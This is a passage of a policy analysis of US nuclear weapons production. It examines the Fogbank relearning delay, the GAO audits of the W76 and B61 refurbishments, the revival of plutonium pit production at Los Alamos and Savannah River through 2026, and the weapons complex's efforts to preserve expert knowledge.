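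*Curating the Stockpile*, a note by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, draws a more optimistic lesson from the Los Alamos article. It argues that NNSA only had to give some emphasis to restoring production, and that Fogbank was therefore no argument for designing a replacement warhead. Y-12 did recover the process and the old warhead stayed in service, which supports the conclusion about replacement. But the note makes the recovery sound easier than it was. Code Blue gave Fogbank about as much emphasis as the weapons complex could, and still missed its deadline.

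NNSA described the new Fogbank as "as good as, if not better than, the original product", and used nearly the same words four times in its page of answers. It offered no measurements, and the new material has never been in a nuclear test, so it cannot match the original's test record. The claim that the new process is better controlled is easier to accept. The old plant got the right amount of impurity by accident, and its workers could not have told if the amount drifted. The new plant adds a known quantity and checks it, a step that engineers can write down and another plant could follow. But they control only the dependence they found, and they found it because the cleaning had changed. Conditions that were the same in both plants would have caused no failures, so the process may still rely on some that nobody has noticed.

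## What the Fogbank delay cost, and whether lost know-how or poor management caused it

Relearning how to make Fogbank put the first refurbished W76 a year behind schedule, and in 2009 people began to argue over whose fault that was. Both sides drew on the unclassified version of a GAO audit for a House subcommittee. The auditors toured Y-12, Pantex and Kansas City, interviewed officials at the laboratories and in the armed services, and published their findings in March 2009. The subcommittee had asked how well NNSA and the Defense Department were managing the refurbishment of the W76 and the B61, not whether the weapons complex was losing its skills, so most of the findings concerned management.

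### Three safeguards

In 2000 NNSA made a plan that was good on paper, with three safeguards against trouble with Fogbank. It would practise on the old pilot line while builders worked on a new plant, which would reduce the number of surprises. It would open the new plant early to leave time to deal with the remaining problems. It would also develop an alternate material that was easier to make, to limit the damage if time ran out.

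NNSA planned the plant's construction backward from a target date of March 2005 and left no time for delays. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify the operators and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about the safety guidelines. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to follow the stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which required, for example, equipment that could withstand an earthquake. The manager of the W76 programme needed the plant more than anyone but had no authority over its construction, which Y-12 ran under a separate NNSA office. When the plant missed its date, the manager took the problem to the head of NNSA's weapons programmes, who did not resolve it. The plant opened about a year late.

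NNSA moved money from the pilot trials to the W87 and B61 refurbishments, which then had higher priority. It resumed the trials in 2004, partly because it already expected the new plant to be late, but GAO found that it still did less pilot work than planned and so missed chances to learn. GAO did not say what NNSA would have learned, and its public report does not mention the impurity that turned out to matter. A longer trial might not have exposed that impurity. If the pilot line cleaned the ingredient in the old way, for instance, it would have kept making good Fogbank without revealing the problem.

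NNSA set the alternate material aside until the Fogbank batches failed in March 2007. The weakness of the computer models was a sound reason to wait, but the Navy's preference for Fogbank was a poorer one because, as the auditors pointed out, continued research might have reassured the Navy. According to agency answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA had no plan in August 2009 to put the alternate in the W76 but was still working to certify it, both as a hedge and because it had already spent the money.

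The pilot trials and the alternate material were easy to postpone because neither would produce anything the Navy was waiting for. A manager who cut them in 2003 saved money at once, and nobody could see the harm until 2007. NNSA more or less admitted this when it told the auditors that funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out its risk-reduction plan for one weapon system, which it did not name.

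### What the $69 million paid for

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems and $23 million on the alternate material. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant on standby in fiscal year 2008, when it should have been assembling refurbished warheads. This included the cost of maintaining the assembly technicians' skills.

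Fogbank was not an expensive failure by the standards of the weapons complex. The overrun came to about 2 per cent of the whole W76 programme's estimated cost of $3,137 million in fiscal year 2009. This percentage is rough because the estimate kept changing, from $2.1 billion in 2004 to $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006. NNSA had changed the share of the warheads it meant to refurbish and which overheads it counted. In 2005, for example, it charged the W76 with part of the cost of the forklift operators who loaded trucks for every weapon. Measured against any of these estimates, the overrun was between 1 and 3 per cent. By comparison, NNSA spent about $480 million on refurbishing another warhead, the W80, before cancelling the work because the military planned to keep fewer W80s.

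The $69 million does not include all the delay's costs. The Navy had planned to start exchanging old warheads for refurbished ones in April 2008. It had to postpone this by a year and replace ageing parts in the old warheads in the meantime, and the auditors did not estimate the cost of that work. NNSA intended to catch up by refurbishing more warheads per year than planned. This required more resources and left less room for error, and NNSA's production officials warned that they might not manage it.

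The total cost was $69 million, including $23 million for the alternate material. A higher figure of $92 million also circulates, but it counts the $23 million twice.

The same $23 million also seems to have caused confusion over the price of the new plant. *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (Godsberg, 2009) notes that the Washington Post reported the plant's cost as $23 million, while the Knoxville News Sentinel had reported $50 million. According to Godsberg, the Post also said the plant was making a "new Fogbank" that NNSA hoped to certify by the end of the year. That sounds like the alternate material, so the Post probably gave the alternate's price as the plant's. The News Sentinel's $50 million is more believable, though no official document among the public sources confirms it.

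The $69 million does not include the plant, whatever it cost, since none of the three items is for construction. Adding the two would give about $119 million, but that total would include a plant NNSA would have needed even if every former operator had still been at work, because Y-12 had dismantled the old one. The $69 million also seems to leave out the years of planned work on the pilot line, whose cost is not public. Outsiders therefore know the rough cost of the delay but not the cost of restoring the ability to make Fogbank.

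The $22 million spent on production problems comes closer to measuring the cost of lost know-how than the full $69 million does. The total also includes $24 million in costs from the delay and $23 million for a safeguard that NNSA had intended to have anyway, which would have cost something even if it had been developed on time.

NNSA was willing to pay to keep its Pantex assembly technicians in practice through one idle year, but nobody did the same for the Fogbank operators through the idle 1990s. On money alone, letting the process lapse and relearning it may have been cheaper. No public source says what it would have cost to keep the Fogbank line ready, but if it was only $5 million a year, the fifteen years from about 1990 to 2005 would have cost $75 million, more than the overrun. The better argument for keeping a line going is that nobody can predict with much confidence how long relearning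 will take, and in this case a fleet of submarines was waiting for the result.

### The W87 and the B61

NNSA had two other refurbishments to learn from. The first was the W87, a warhead for land-based missiles. GAO had reported in December 2000 that design and production problems had added about two years to the schedule and over $300 million to the cost, more than four times what the Fogbank delay cost. The auditors blamed weak management and unclear leadership, but they also traced the production problems to the difficulty of restarting an "atrophied" complex, including safety issues and the training of technicians.

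NNSA recorded what it had learned in a report on the W87, which advised managers to demonstrate each process early and often and warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. NNSA followed the advice about early demonstration when it set an early date for the Fogbank plant. Yet it dropped the alternate material partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. GAO does not date the W87 document, so the warning may have come after that decision. If NNSA's managers used the document to plan the plant, they had the warning before the batches failed. They did not return to the alternate material until they had no choice.

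A written lesson like this has the same weakness as the textbook symptoms that Polanyi's medical students could not apply at the bedside. A manager who reads that an assumption is "often wrong" still cannot tell whether it is wrong this time. The managers of the W76 programme had ranked Fogbank among their highest risks, so they were hardly complacent, but they evidently did not think the lesson applied to their own confidence in the old process.

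The B61 is the more complicated comparison. The laboratories and plants concluded in a 2001 study that they could finish the first refurbished bomb by September 2008. NNSA, which had wanted it by September 2004, settled on June 2006 because Y-12 had limited capacity and NNSA wanted the bombs finished before full production of the W76 began. NNSA described the schedule as "success-oriented" in its own plan. To meet it, NNSA ran development and preparation for production at the same time, assuming it could reuse critical materials from the old bombs, the most important of which was a plastic.

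NNSA spent $11 million trying and failing to replace this material before taking the original from decommissioned bombs. It had never needed a substitute. The old plastic failed only under certain conditions, and GAO found that the military no longer used the bomb in those conditions. NNSA was testing against requirements written in the 1960s. Strategic Command, which is responsible for such requirements, should have reviewed them in 2001 or 2002. It told NNSA two years later that this requirement was unnecessary, but didn't change it until March 2006.

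This is close to the reverse of what happened with Fogbank. The B61 specification included a 1960s requirement long after it had stopped mattering, whereas at Y-12 nobody had written down something that did matter. In both cases, the engineers had a written description but nobody available to tell them which parts were important. A retired officer who remembered why the military had asked for the B61 requirement might have saved NNSA the $11 million, just as a retired operator might have pointed out the new cleaning equipment at Y-12.

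| Refurbishment | Main difficulty | Extra cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| W87 | Restarting disused production; weak management | Over $300 million | About two years |
| B61 | Plastic seemed unfit for reuse; substitute failed | $11 million for the substitute; cost per bomb almost doubled | None against the final schedule, after NNSA cut the number of bombs |
| W76 | Relearning Fogbank | $69 million | One year |

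The B61 is also a reason to question the decision to shelve the alternate to Fogbank. Developing a substitute plastic could fail after several years, so work on a substitute for Fogbank should not have waited until the original had failed. NNSA was fortunate that it never had to rely on a substitute.

### Eroded expertise or bad management

The public argument began in May 2009, when the Los Angeles Times reported that the delay appeared to confirm old fears about an "erosion of technical expertise" as Cold War scientists and engineers retired. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, told the paper that he did not know how "we forgot how to make fogbank", but that he did not think the delay had affected the deterrent at all. Sidney Drell, a physicist at Stanford, gave the opposing view in the same report, calling the scientific programme that supports the stockpile a terrific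 success.

Part of the dispute that followed was about the warhead's arming, fuzing and firing system, not Fogbank. NNSA had announced in February that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76, but an engineer at Pantex told the newspaper that the warhead was there in pieces. NNSA's spokesman said a federal council had accepted the design, which technically made the warhead part of the stockpile. He said Fogbank was no longer a problem and the only remaining issue was a possible minor defect in the arming, fuzing and firing system.

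Arms Control Wonk's *W76 Problems Seem Overblown* (2009), a post by Jeffrey Lewis, accused the newspaper of conflating a problem with the arming system and the older problems with Fogbank. By his count, 952 of the article's 1,133 words were about old worries over Fogbank. The difference mattered to him because the arming system is outside the nuclear part of the warhead, so engineers can replace it without a nuclear test to show that the weapon still works. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had brought the story to the newspaper, insisted that Fogbank was still holding up delivery. Arms Control Wonk's *Show me the FOGBANK* (2009) pointed out that only one of them could be right.

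Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, sided with NNSA after a Knoxville reporter learned that some W76s were fully assembled and ready for delivery. Those finished warheads would be hard to explain if the plant still could not make Fogbank. They also mean that Fogbank should not be blamed for all of the two-year delay reported by the Los Angeles Times. GAO attributed one year to Fogbank.

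Lewis thought NNSA had "badly managed" the production of Fogbank, but he denied that this justified alarm about the nation's ability to maintain its deterrent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) went further and argued that the audit showed terrible mismanagement of both refurbishments rather than a lack of technical expertise.

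The Center supported this with a long quotation from the audit, but an ellipsis omits the auditors' statement that NNSA had recognised that it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities to manufacture Fogbank". The cut was probably made to save space, since it also removes the account of how the three safeguards failed, which would have helped the Center's case. Still, a reader who saw only the quotation would not know that the auditors had found lost expertise as well as mismanagement.

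Two months later, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a more careful claim in *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009). Walter Pincus had written in the Washington Post that Fogbank showed the weaknesses critics had long complained of, including the lack of a trained workforce and modern facilities. The Center replied that poor planning and incompetent management had "as much, if not more" to do with the trouble, which allows for both causes and disputes only how much each contributed. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Refurbishment Problems Reported* (2009) also presented the audit as a list of management failures, and said that NNSA had underestimated the time needed to make Fogbank. But NNSA's two-year estimate was roughly right, and it had only one of those years left because the plant was late.

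### Testing the two readings

The dates are the strongest evidence that poor management caused the delay. The plant opened in about March 2006 and was producing usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008. If it had opened on time, a year earlier, and the relearning had taken just as long, Fogbank would have been ready in the spring of 2007, before the original September deadline for the first warhead. GAO observed that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's.

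The match is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that NNSA would have put the same effort into solving the problem a year earlier. The emergency programme of 2007 brought in the laboratories and other plants because a deadline was six months away. With eighteen months left, the same bad batches might have seemed like ordinary start-up problems, and Y-12 might have worked on them alone for longer.

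If the plant had opened just as late but with a crew that had been making Fogbank all along, the new cleaning method would probably still have spoiled the first batches. But the crew would have had recent good batches for comparison, and a year might well have been enough. On this view, the late opening did so much damage only because the engineers had so much to relearn. Lost knowledge created the risk, and NNSA's management decided how much time the engineers had to deal with it. If either the knowledge had been kept or the plant had opened on time, the first warhead would probably have been on time or nearly so.

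If lost know-how and poor management were both necessary for the delay, which one a person calls "the cause" mostly depends on which decision they have in mind. By 2000 the operators had left, and good management could not restore their practice. Managers could still control the schedule, the pilot funding and the work on the alternate, and the audit fairly criticizes how they did so. Officials closing a production line in the early 1990s could have kept better records or stored samples. Not doing so was also a management decision, even if an understandable one, and it is how the know-how was lost. The Center's distinction between incompetent management and eroded expertise is therefore hard to maintain for that period.

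It does not hold up entirely for the later period either, because some of the mismanagement was itself a loss of skill. Y-12 had not built a manufacturing plant for thirty years. GAO thought that Y-12's lack of recent experience in running construction projects and applying safety guidelines had made trouble more likely, and the delays came from start-up preparations and a dispute over safety guidelines. The military side of the B61 work had a similar problem. Air Force officials told the auditors that the officer overseeing the project for them had lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do it, and had not alerted them to serious concerns about the testing. The Defense Department complained that the audit put too much of the blame on it and left out other technical problems at NNSA. A weapons complex can lose managerial skills as well as those of its chemists and machinists, because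 knowing how long it takes to certify a plant is also something people learn by doing it.

The two sides also meant different things by expertise. Coyle was talking about one process, and the audit supports him, although NNSA said it had never lost the recipe. The Los Angeles Times suggested a decline across the department, for which Fogbank is much weaker evidence. Within about a year of discovering the bad batches, people in the complex worked out what was wrong with a material that none of them had made before. They could not have done that if the organisation had lost its general competence. However, they had the highest priority and help from private companies, which the complex could not give to every old process at the same time.

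The audit's nine recommendations dealt only with management. GAO asked NNSA to set realistic schedules with time for the unexpected, to include the cost of safeguards in each programme's budget, and to make the builders of new plants work to the warhead programme's needs. None of the recommendations asked anyone to record how a plant makes a material, or to keep the people who know. NNSA generally agreed with them and promised formal checkpoints at which senior managers would have to accept a risk, reduce it or delay the work. These changes should make it harder to drop a safeguard quietly, but they would not help with a risk that nobody has identified, except by leaving some spare time in the schedule.

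### The replacement warhead

People cared about the diagnosis because it seemed to bear on whether the United States should build new warheads. The Bush administration had promoted the Reliable Replacement Warhead partly by predicting that ageing warheads would eventually develop many more defects. Congress refused to fund the new warhead for a second year running, including a request for $10 million to develop the design further, and Lewis, in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*, called the programme "effectively dead". The audit came out later, so Fogbank cannot have decided the matter, but it gave supporters of new weapons a vivid example. A Defense News editorial, quoted in a reply by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said that engineers refurbishing the W76 had forgotten key skills and warned against failing to develop new weapons.

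In July 2009, six senators from both parties asked President Obama to provide a ten-year estimate of spending on the nuclear stockpile along with a new arms treaty with Russia. Pincus connected their letter to Fogbank. The Center replied that the letter had much broader origins, but it did not doubt that one of the six, Jon Kyl, had considered using Fogbank to promote what it called his "new weapons, new facilities" agenda.

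The Los Angeles Times noted that many arms control advocates feared a loss of expertise could become an argument for resuming nuclear tests. Opponents of new weapons therefore had a reason to prefer bad management as the explanation, since better managers could fix the problem while the old warheads and the test moratorium stayed in place. Godsberg drew a different conclusion, arguing that the country should replace its complicated warheads with much simpler ones that would not need such hazardous materials.

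Neither diagnosis leads to a policy as directly as its supporters hoped. If skills are fading, designing a new warhead would give people practice, but so would refurbishing old ones on a steady schedule. If NNSA manages badly, that is at least as much a reason to doubt that it could produce a new warhead. GAO raised this doubt because NNSA planned to run the replacement programme under the same procedure it had failed to follow on the B61. GAO also questioned whether NNSA could design a weapon that the military would trust without a nuclear test.

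One attraction of a new warhead was that the plants would not have had to repeat some old processes. But its makers would have had to develop new processes with new materials and suppliers, and the substitute plastic for the B61 suggests that this can cause problems. They would also have lacked the one advantage the Fogbank engineers had, which was knowing that somebody had once made the material successfully.

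## Plutonium pits: restarting production after Rocky Flats

Y-12 was making usable Fogbank about eight years after NNSA decided to refurbish the W76. The weapons complex has spent much longer restoring its ability to make pits, the plutonium cores of a warhead's first stage, and in late 2026 it is still far from finished. The pit programme is far larger than the Fogbank effort and harder to interpret, because making pits requires special buildings for handling plutonium, and a delay that seems to come from lost skill may be due only to late construction.

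### From Rocky Flats to Los Alamos

Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that had made the pits, closed while the government still had work for it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Plutonium Pit Production Fact Sheet* (2026), which argues against making more pits, attributes the shutdown to a 1989 FBI raid that was part of an investigation into environmental crimes. A raid gives managers little chance to record how the operators work, though the staff still have their skills immediately afterward.

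The government did not officially reassign pit production until 1997, when it moved the work to Los Alamos, which had made the first pits, and capped output at 20 a year. The laboratory began producing pits for the W88, a submarine-launched warhead, ten years later. It made 31 of them between 2007 and 2011, according to Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*.

So the United States went about eighteen years without making pits for its warheads. No site officially had the job for the first eight, so those years can't be used to judge how hard pit production was to relearn. The following ten are a better measure, but still a rough one, because Los Alamos presumably spent part of that time on equipment and part on establishing, without a nuclear test, that the armed forces could trust a pit from a different plant.

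Los Alamos made thirty-one pits in five calendar years, or about six a year, less than a third of what the cap allowed. This was enough to show that the laboratory could make a pit of the required quality, but it gave the staff little practice in making them at a steady rate. The laboratory completed its next pit for the stockpile thirteen years later, in 2024. Someone who was 45 when the W88 work ended would have been 58, so some of the experienced staff were probably still working but close to retirement.

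### The target of 80 pits a year

According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, Congress required NNSA in 2015 to expand pit production by 2030. NNSA's present plan, adopted in 2018, is to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Congress wrote the total of 80 a year into law in 2019. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Pit Production at Savannah River Site; Aiken, South Carolina* records the official decision to convert an unfinished reactor-fuel factory into the second plant. The department wanted the plant to make at least 50 pits a year, with enough spare capacity for a short-term surge to help the country reach 80 a year from 2030.

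The Savannah River plant is no longer expected to be ready in time. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) asked for money to reach 80 pits a year "as close to 2030 as possible". GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, an audit of the agency's large construction projects, puts completion of the plant's main building at September 2035, and officials told the auditors it might be later. Unless Los Alamos makes far more than 30 pits a year, the country will miss the target by at least five years.

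NNSA has started to study that possibility in a draft environmental review, which it prepared after a federal judge's ruling and released in April 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, the review considers making as many as 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River, although the policy remains 30 and 50. It also considers making all 80 at a single site. Arms Control Today's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* reports that NNSA argued Congress had limited its choices by instructing it to pursue production at both sites.

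Critics dispute the target of 80 pits a year. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complains that NNSA has never published evidence for the size of the programme, and cites a Union of Concerned Scientists finding that no established military or technical need supports that rate. One public justification is that old pits deteriorate, but JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, has concluded that they are ageing slowly. If that is right, existing warheads do not need new pits soon, and a late plant is more of an expense than a danger. A delay would still be a problem for a new warhead that needs new pits by a fixed date.

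### Output and cost by late 2026

The new pits are for the W87-1, a warhead planned for land-based missiles. In October 2024 NNSA accepted the first W87-1 pit from Los Alamos as "war reserve", meaning good enough for the stockpile, and marked it with a diamond stamp. The number produced since then is not public. Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives* reports that the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said the laboratory had "exceeded all" its production objectives but that he could not give the number. Outsiders know neither the objectives nor the output, so they can't infer much from his statement.

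Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the progress more modestly in April 2026, a year and a half after the first pit, when he told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary* also reports a goal of 100 pits during the Trump administration, which ends in January 2029. The laboratory would have to average about 36 a year to meet that goal, starting from zero at the time of Wright's testimony. NNSA plans to reach a rate of 30 a year only in December 2028. Either Los Alamos had already made many pits by April or the goal is very optimistic.

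Greg Mello, director of the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog, told The Washington Times (2025) that pit production was six to eight years behind schedule and would not reach 30 a year until 2030 or 2031. Mello has long opposed the programme, but the government also had doubts. In August 2025 James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, ordered a special study of pit production.

The budgets are easier to follow than the output. The figures below come mainly from GAO's audit and the Department of Energy's *Office of Project Management Project Dashboard* (2026), its August list of projects with approved budgets.

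| Project | Earlier figure | Later figure | Date to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River, main building | $6.9–11.1 billion | Possibly over $22 billion | September 2035 or later |
| Savannah River, training centre | $370 million | $1.4 billion | 2028 |
| Los Alamos, equipment for the first 30 pits a year | $1.86 billion | $2.24 billion | December 2028, for the rate of 30 |
| Los Alamos, removal of old equipment | $529 million | $539 million | December 2028, for the rate of 30 |
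| Los Alamos, further equipment for reliable output | Under review | No approved budget in August 2026 | Not settled |

The cost increase at Savannah River is slightly larger than it looks, because the range of $6.9 to $11.1 billion in NNSA (2021) covered the whole plant, which the agency later divided into separate projects. A fair comparison should therefore add the cost of the training centre to that of the main building. At Los Alamos, the department rates the main equipment project "green", meaning it expects the project to meet its budget, but that budget is already 20 per cent above the original.

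On 15 October 2026 the department approved a formal cost and schedule for the Savannah River main building and allowed full construction to begin (Defense Daily, *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*). GAO's $22 billion figure predates this decision and covers only construction, whereas Congress has been asking for the cost of building and running the whole pit enterprise. NNSA first promised GAO a complete estimate for September 2025 and then for 2026. As of April 2026 it had produced none that met GAO's standards. Members of Congress raised the strategy and cost of pit production at hearings, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)* (Fink and Nikitin 2026), a Congressional Research Service profile of the agency's latest budget request.

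### Why the plants are late

Most of the problems that officials have described at Savannah River come from design and construction. NNSA changed the design to add space for future work and to remove single points of failure, places where one breakdown would stop production. The contractor then missed its performance targets and delivered design documents late. In May 2025, the material it submitted for an independent cost estimate was too incomplete to use. In its evaluation for that year, quoted by the campaign group SRS Watch, NNSA found that the contractor had "underperformed in project execution".

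To save time, NNSA let the project set its budget when the design was 60 per cent complete, instead of the 90 per cent the department's rules normally require, and started some construction before the budget was set. GAO had criticised a similar overlap of development and production in the B61 refurbishment. The risk may be smaller here, because officials expected the design to be close to 90 per cent complete before the contractor resubmitted its cost figures in 2026.

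Overruns like these are common across the weapons complex, including on projects that do not involve pits. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on NNSA projects already under construction had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025. Two buildings for uranium work at Y-12 accounted for about 80 per cent of the total. A lithium plant there, still in design, may cost over $6 billion, up from an estimate of at most $1.5 billion, which is a larger proportional increase than Savannah River's. Officials blamed an inadequate early design and flawed planning assumptions. The price of the pit plant is therefore poor evidence of how much pit-making skill the country lost, and better evidence that NNSA and its contractors are bad at estimating and managing large nuclear building projects.

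Money and priorities slowed both sites. Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* reports a GAO finding that Los Alamos had delayed installing equipment partly because it put its resources into finishing the first W87-1 pit. That choice was defensible because a finished pit shows that the steps work together, though not that the plant can repeat them thirty times a year.

In April 2024 NNSA approved a new plan for Los Alamos that prioritizes the equipment needed for the first 30 pits a year. The laboratory moved more than fifty less critical items into a later project, which nearly doubled in size and will cost more and take longer than planned. That project is meant to make output reliable by removing single points of failure. Until it is finished, one broken machine could interrupt production. Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina complained that the Department of Energy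 had moved $149 million from the Savannah River plant in his state to pit work at Los Alamos, according to Defense Daily's *Graham Criticizes DoE Reprogramming Of Savannah River Funds To Los Alamos*.

Safety rules are harder to separate from construction, because they shape every building where people handle plutonium. Workers do much of this handling in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls, and Los Alamos had trouble buying enough of them. The environmental review has also taken officials' time, though nobody has attributed a particular delay to it.

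New processes do not seem to be a major cause so far. The Department of Energy (2022) described the Savannah River design as a joint effort with Los Alamos that builds on existing pit production technologies. GAO counted 33 critical technologies in the main building and 113 in the later Los Alamos equipment project. NNSA reported that all of them had reached at least level 7 on the department's scale of technical maturity, the minimum the department requires before a project can set its budget. But the scale rates equipment and gives little information about the people who will operate it.

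Officials told GAO that the Savannah River project had trouble hiring qualified design engineers, who design the building and its equipment rather than make pits. Any shortage of people who can make pits would appear later, when there is a plant for them to run. Y-12 likewise discovered the gaps in its knowledge of Fogbank only after its new plant had opened.

### Training operators before the plant exists

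To reduce this risk, NNSA is building a non-nuclear training centre at Savannah River, where operators will practise on the same kinds of equipment as in the main building, using substitutes for plutonium. *SRS begins early construction on SRPPF training facility* (2025), published by the contractor, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, argues that the plant can reach its full rate sooner after opening if operators develop their skills during construction. Early construction began in October 2025, and the contractor's *NNSA announces approval to begin full construction of SRS specialized training facility* reports that NNSA later approved full construction at $1.4 billion. The first equipment had arrived by September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility*.

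Unlike the Fogbank pilot trials, this rehearsal has its own building and budget. NNSA first expected to spend $370 million, but the estimate rose above $2 billion after it decided that the equipment should closely match the main building's. In August 2025 it dropped some requirements for the gloveboxes, which lowered the cost considerably. Trainees will lose little if those requirements concerned containing plutonium, since they won't handle any, but they may be less prepared for the real work if the requirements affected how a glovebox feels to work in.

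Substitute materials also limit what people can learn. An operator can learn the sequence of steps, the reach of the gloves and what to do when a machine jams, but only experience with plutonium will show how much of what they learned from the substitute was wrong. The centre also will not reveal an unknown condition that matters only with plutonium.

Another problem is that the training centre should be ready in 2028, but the main building no earlier than September 2035. When NNSA approved the concept of a separate centre, it still hoped to finish the plant by 2032 to 2035, and an NNSA official was still citing 2032 in testimony to Congress reported by the Exchange Monitor. The first trainees could now wait seven years or more before making a pit. They can keep practising, and the contractor can hire in stages, but some trainees will leave, and those who stay will have experience only on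 a simulator. The gap would do less harm if they spent part of it working at Los Alamos.

Los Alamos has the country's only recent experience of making pits, so its staff are the obvious people to train workers at Savannah River. But NNSA also wants them to raise output from a small, undisclosed number to 30 a year by the end of 2028. The Chiles Commission found the same conflict in the 1990s, when senior engineers had no time to train anyone. Los Alamos is planning its own training centre, but GAO listed the centre among the projects with design changes or problems, and it was not on the department's August 2026 list of projects with approved budgets. The centre is therefore unlikely to train many of the people who must meet the 2028 target.

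Officials often count staff in ways that do not help with this question. In its 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy noted that NNSA's enterprise had gained 13,000 people when the agency took over the contract for running the Savannah River Site. Those people already worked at the site in many different jobs, so the transfer added no new pit makers. The useful figures would be how many operators have qualified to work on each step without supervision, how long qualification took, and how many of those operators left.

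### Pits and Fogbank compared

The first gap in pit production lasted eighteen years. Y-12 went about nineteen years without making Fogbank, if the old plant stopped making it in 1989. A gap that long lasts most of a career and leaves a workforce with few experienced people in mid-career. In both cases, the new makers also worked in a different building from the old ones.

The complex kept up more small-scale work on pits than on Fogbank, for which Y-12 had only an idle pilot line. When NNSA chose Los Alamos in 2018 to make 30 pits a year, the laboratory had already made 31 pits for the W88, the last of them seven years earlier. Los Alamos still took another six years to complete the first W87-1 pit. The W87-1 is a different warhead, and NNSA was refitting the plant at the same time, so the six years are weak evidence that occasional production does little good. Without the W88 work, the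 second restart might have taken as long as the first.

The makers could not check their work with a nuclear test in either case. NNSA describes the W87-1 as a newly manufactured warhead that follows a previously tested design, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA ‘Diamond-Stamped’ First Plutonium Pit For W87-1 Warhead*. Inspectors can compare a new pit with its specification, and Los Alamos now uses the first accepted pit as a model for the others. Both checks help to make the new pits alike, but they can't detect a difference from the tested weapon that nobody has thought to specify, which is the kind that caused the trouble with Fogbank. Y-12 was lucky that its bad batches were visibly bad, whereas a pit with a hidden fault of this kind might pass every inspection.

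Nobody has reported such a fault in a pit, but secrecy might keep the public from hearing of one. The number of rejected pits would help, because workers who discard many without knowing why are still learning the process. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether Los Alamos has mastered the process or only produced some good pits.

The comparison with Fogbank is weakest on cost. The Fogbank delay cost $69 million, while the main building at Savannah River alone may cost $22 billion, over three hundred times as much. But the $22 billion is almost entirely for a plant, which the Fogbank figure leaves out. The new plant is meant to make at least 50 pits a year, a capacity Los Alamos has never had, so the United States might have needed something similar after Rocky Flats closed even if it had kept every machinist at work. Keeping a small team in practice would have cost far less, but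 it would not have replaced the building.

NNSA may also have an alternative that it lacked with Fogbank. Mello said his group had heard that the agency might put recertified old pits into some W87-1 warheads to meet its deadlines. NNSA did much the same for the B61. Reusing old pits would ease the pressure on Los Alamos, but the new operators would make fewer pits and get less of the practice they need.

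## What the weapons complex has done since 1999 to keep skills alive

The United States let its skill at making pits lapse and now has to rebuild it. Since the Chiles Commission reported in 1999, the weapons complex has also tried to keep the skills it still had by recording what its experts know, teaching courses, pairing newcomers with veterans, calling back retirees and doing some design work partly for practice.

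### Archives and recorded interviews

Los Alamos National Laboratory established a classified library, the National Security Research Center, in 2019. The library holds tens of millions of items, from wartime notebooks to film of nuclear tests. Staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of weapons documents (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

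The laboratory therefore built Terrier, a search tool that runs on its classified network. Staff first interviewed weapons experts about the main concepts in their work and mapped how these were connected. Language models now summarise the scanned documents and pick out keywords that link each document to the map. Researchers can type a question, get results from the documents themselves, and ask follow-up questions. Terrier covers more than two million documents so far. Earlier scanning software often misread old typed and handwritten pages, which made the index unreliable. Better software has reduced this problem, but a researcher who finds nothing still can't be sure whether no record exists or the software misread the page.

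A separate team films experienced staff explaining how they worked and why they made particular decisions. In about eight years it has made more than 100 recordings, many of them with people close to retirement. The technical workforce numbers about 3,000. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, told the magazine that scientists in the testing years were too busy to preserve what they knew. Knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone", he said.

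The team designing the W93, a new submarine-launched warhead, is trying to avoid this by writing down its decisions as it makes them. This should work better than an interview thirty years later, because the designers still remember the options they rejected and have the calculations at hand. The team also has an online package of background material for new members. The laboratory estimates that it saves each of them 55 hours of searching, which is useful but small compared with the years it takes to train a weapon designer.

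The 55 hours are also Los Alamos National Laboratory's own estimate, and the only figure it gave for the benefit of any of its archives. Counts of scanned pages and filmed interviews show how much the laboratory has preserved. A better test would be how often someone used an old record to solve a production or design problem, and how often they searched and found that the crucial detail was missing.

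### Courses

TITANS, a three-year Los Alamos course for designers that began in 1996, has 10 to 15 students from the divisions for theoretical design and computational physics. They spend up to 20 hours a week on it. In GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), laboratory officials compared finishing the course to earning a doctorate. They encouraged staff to take it but did not require it.

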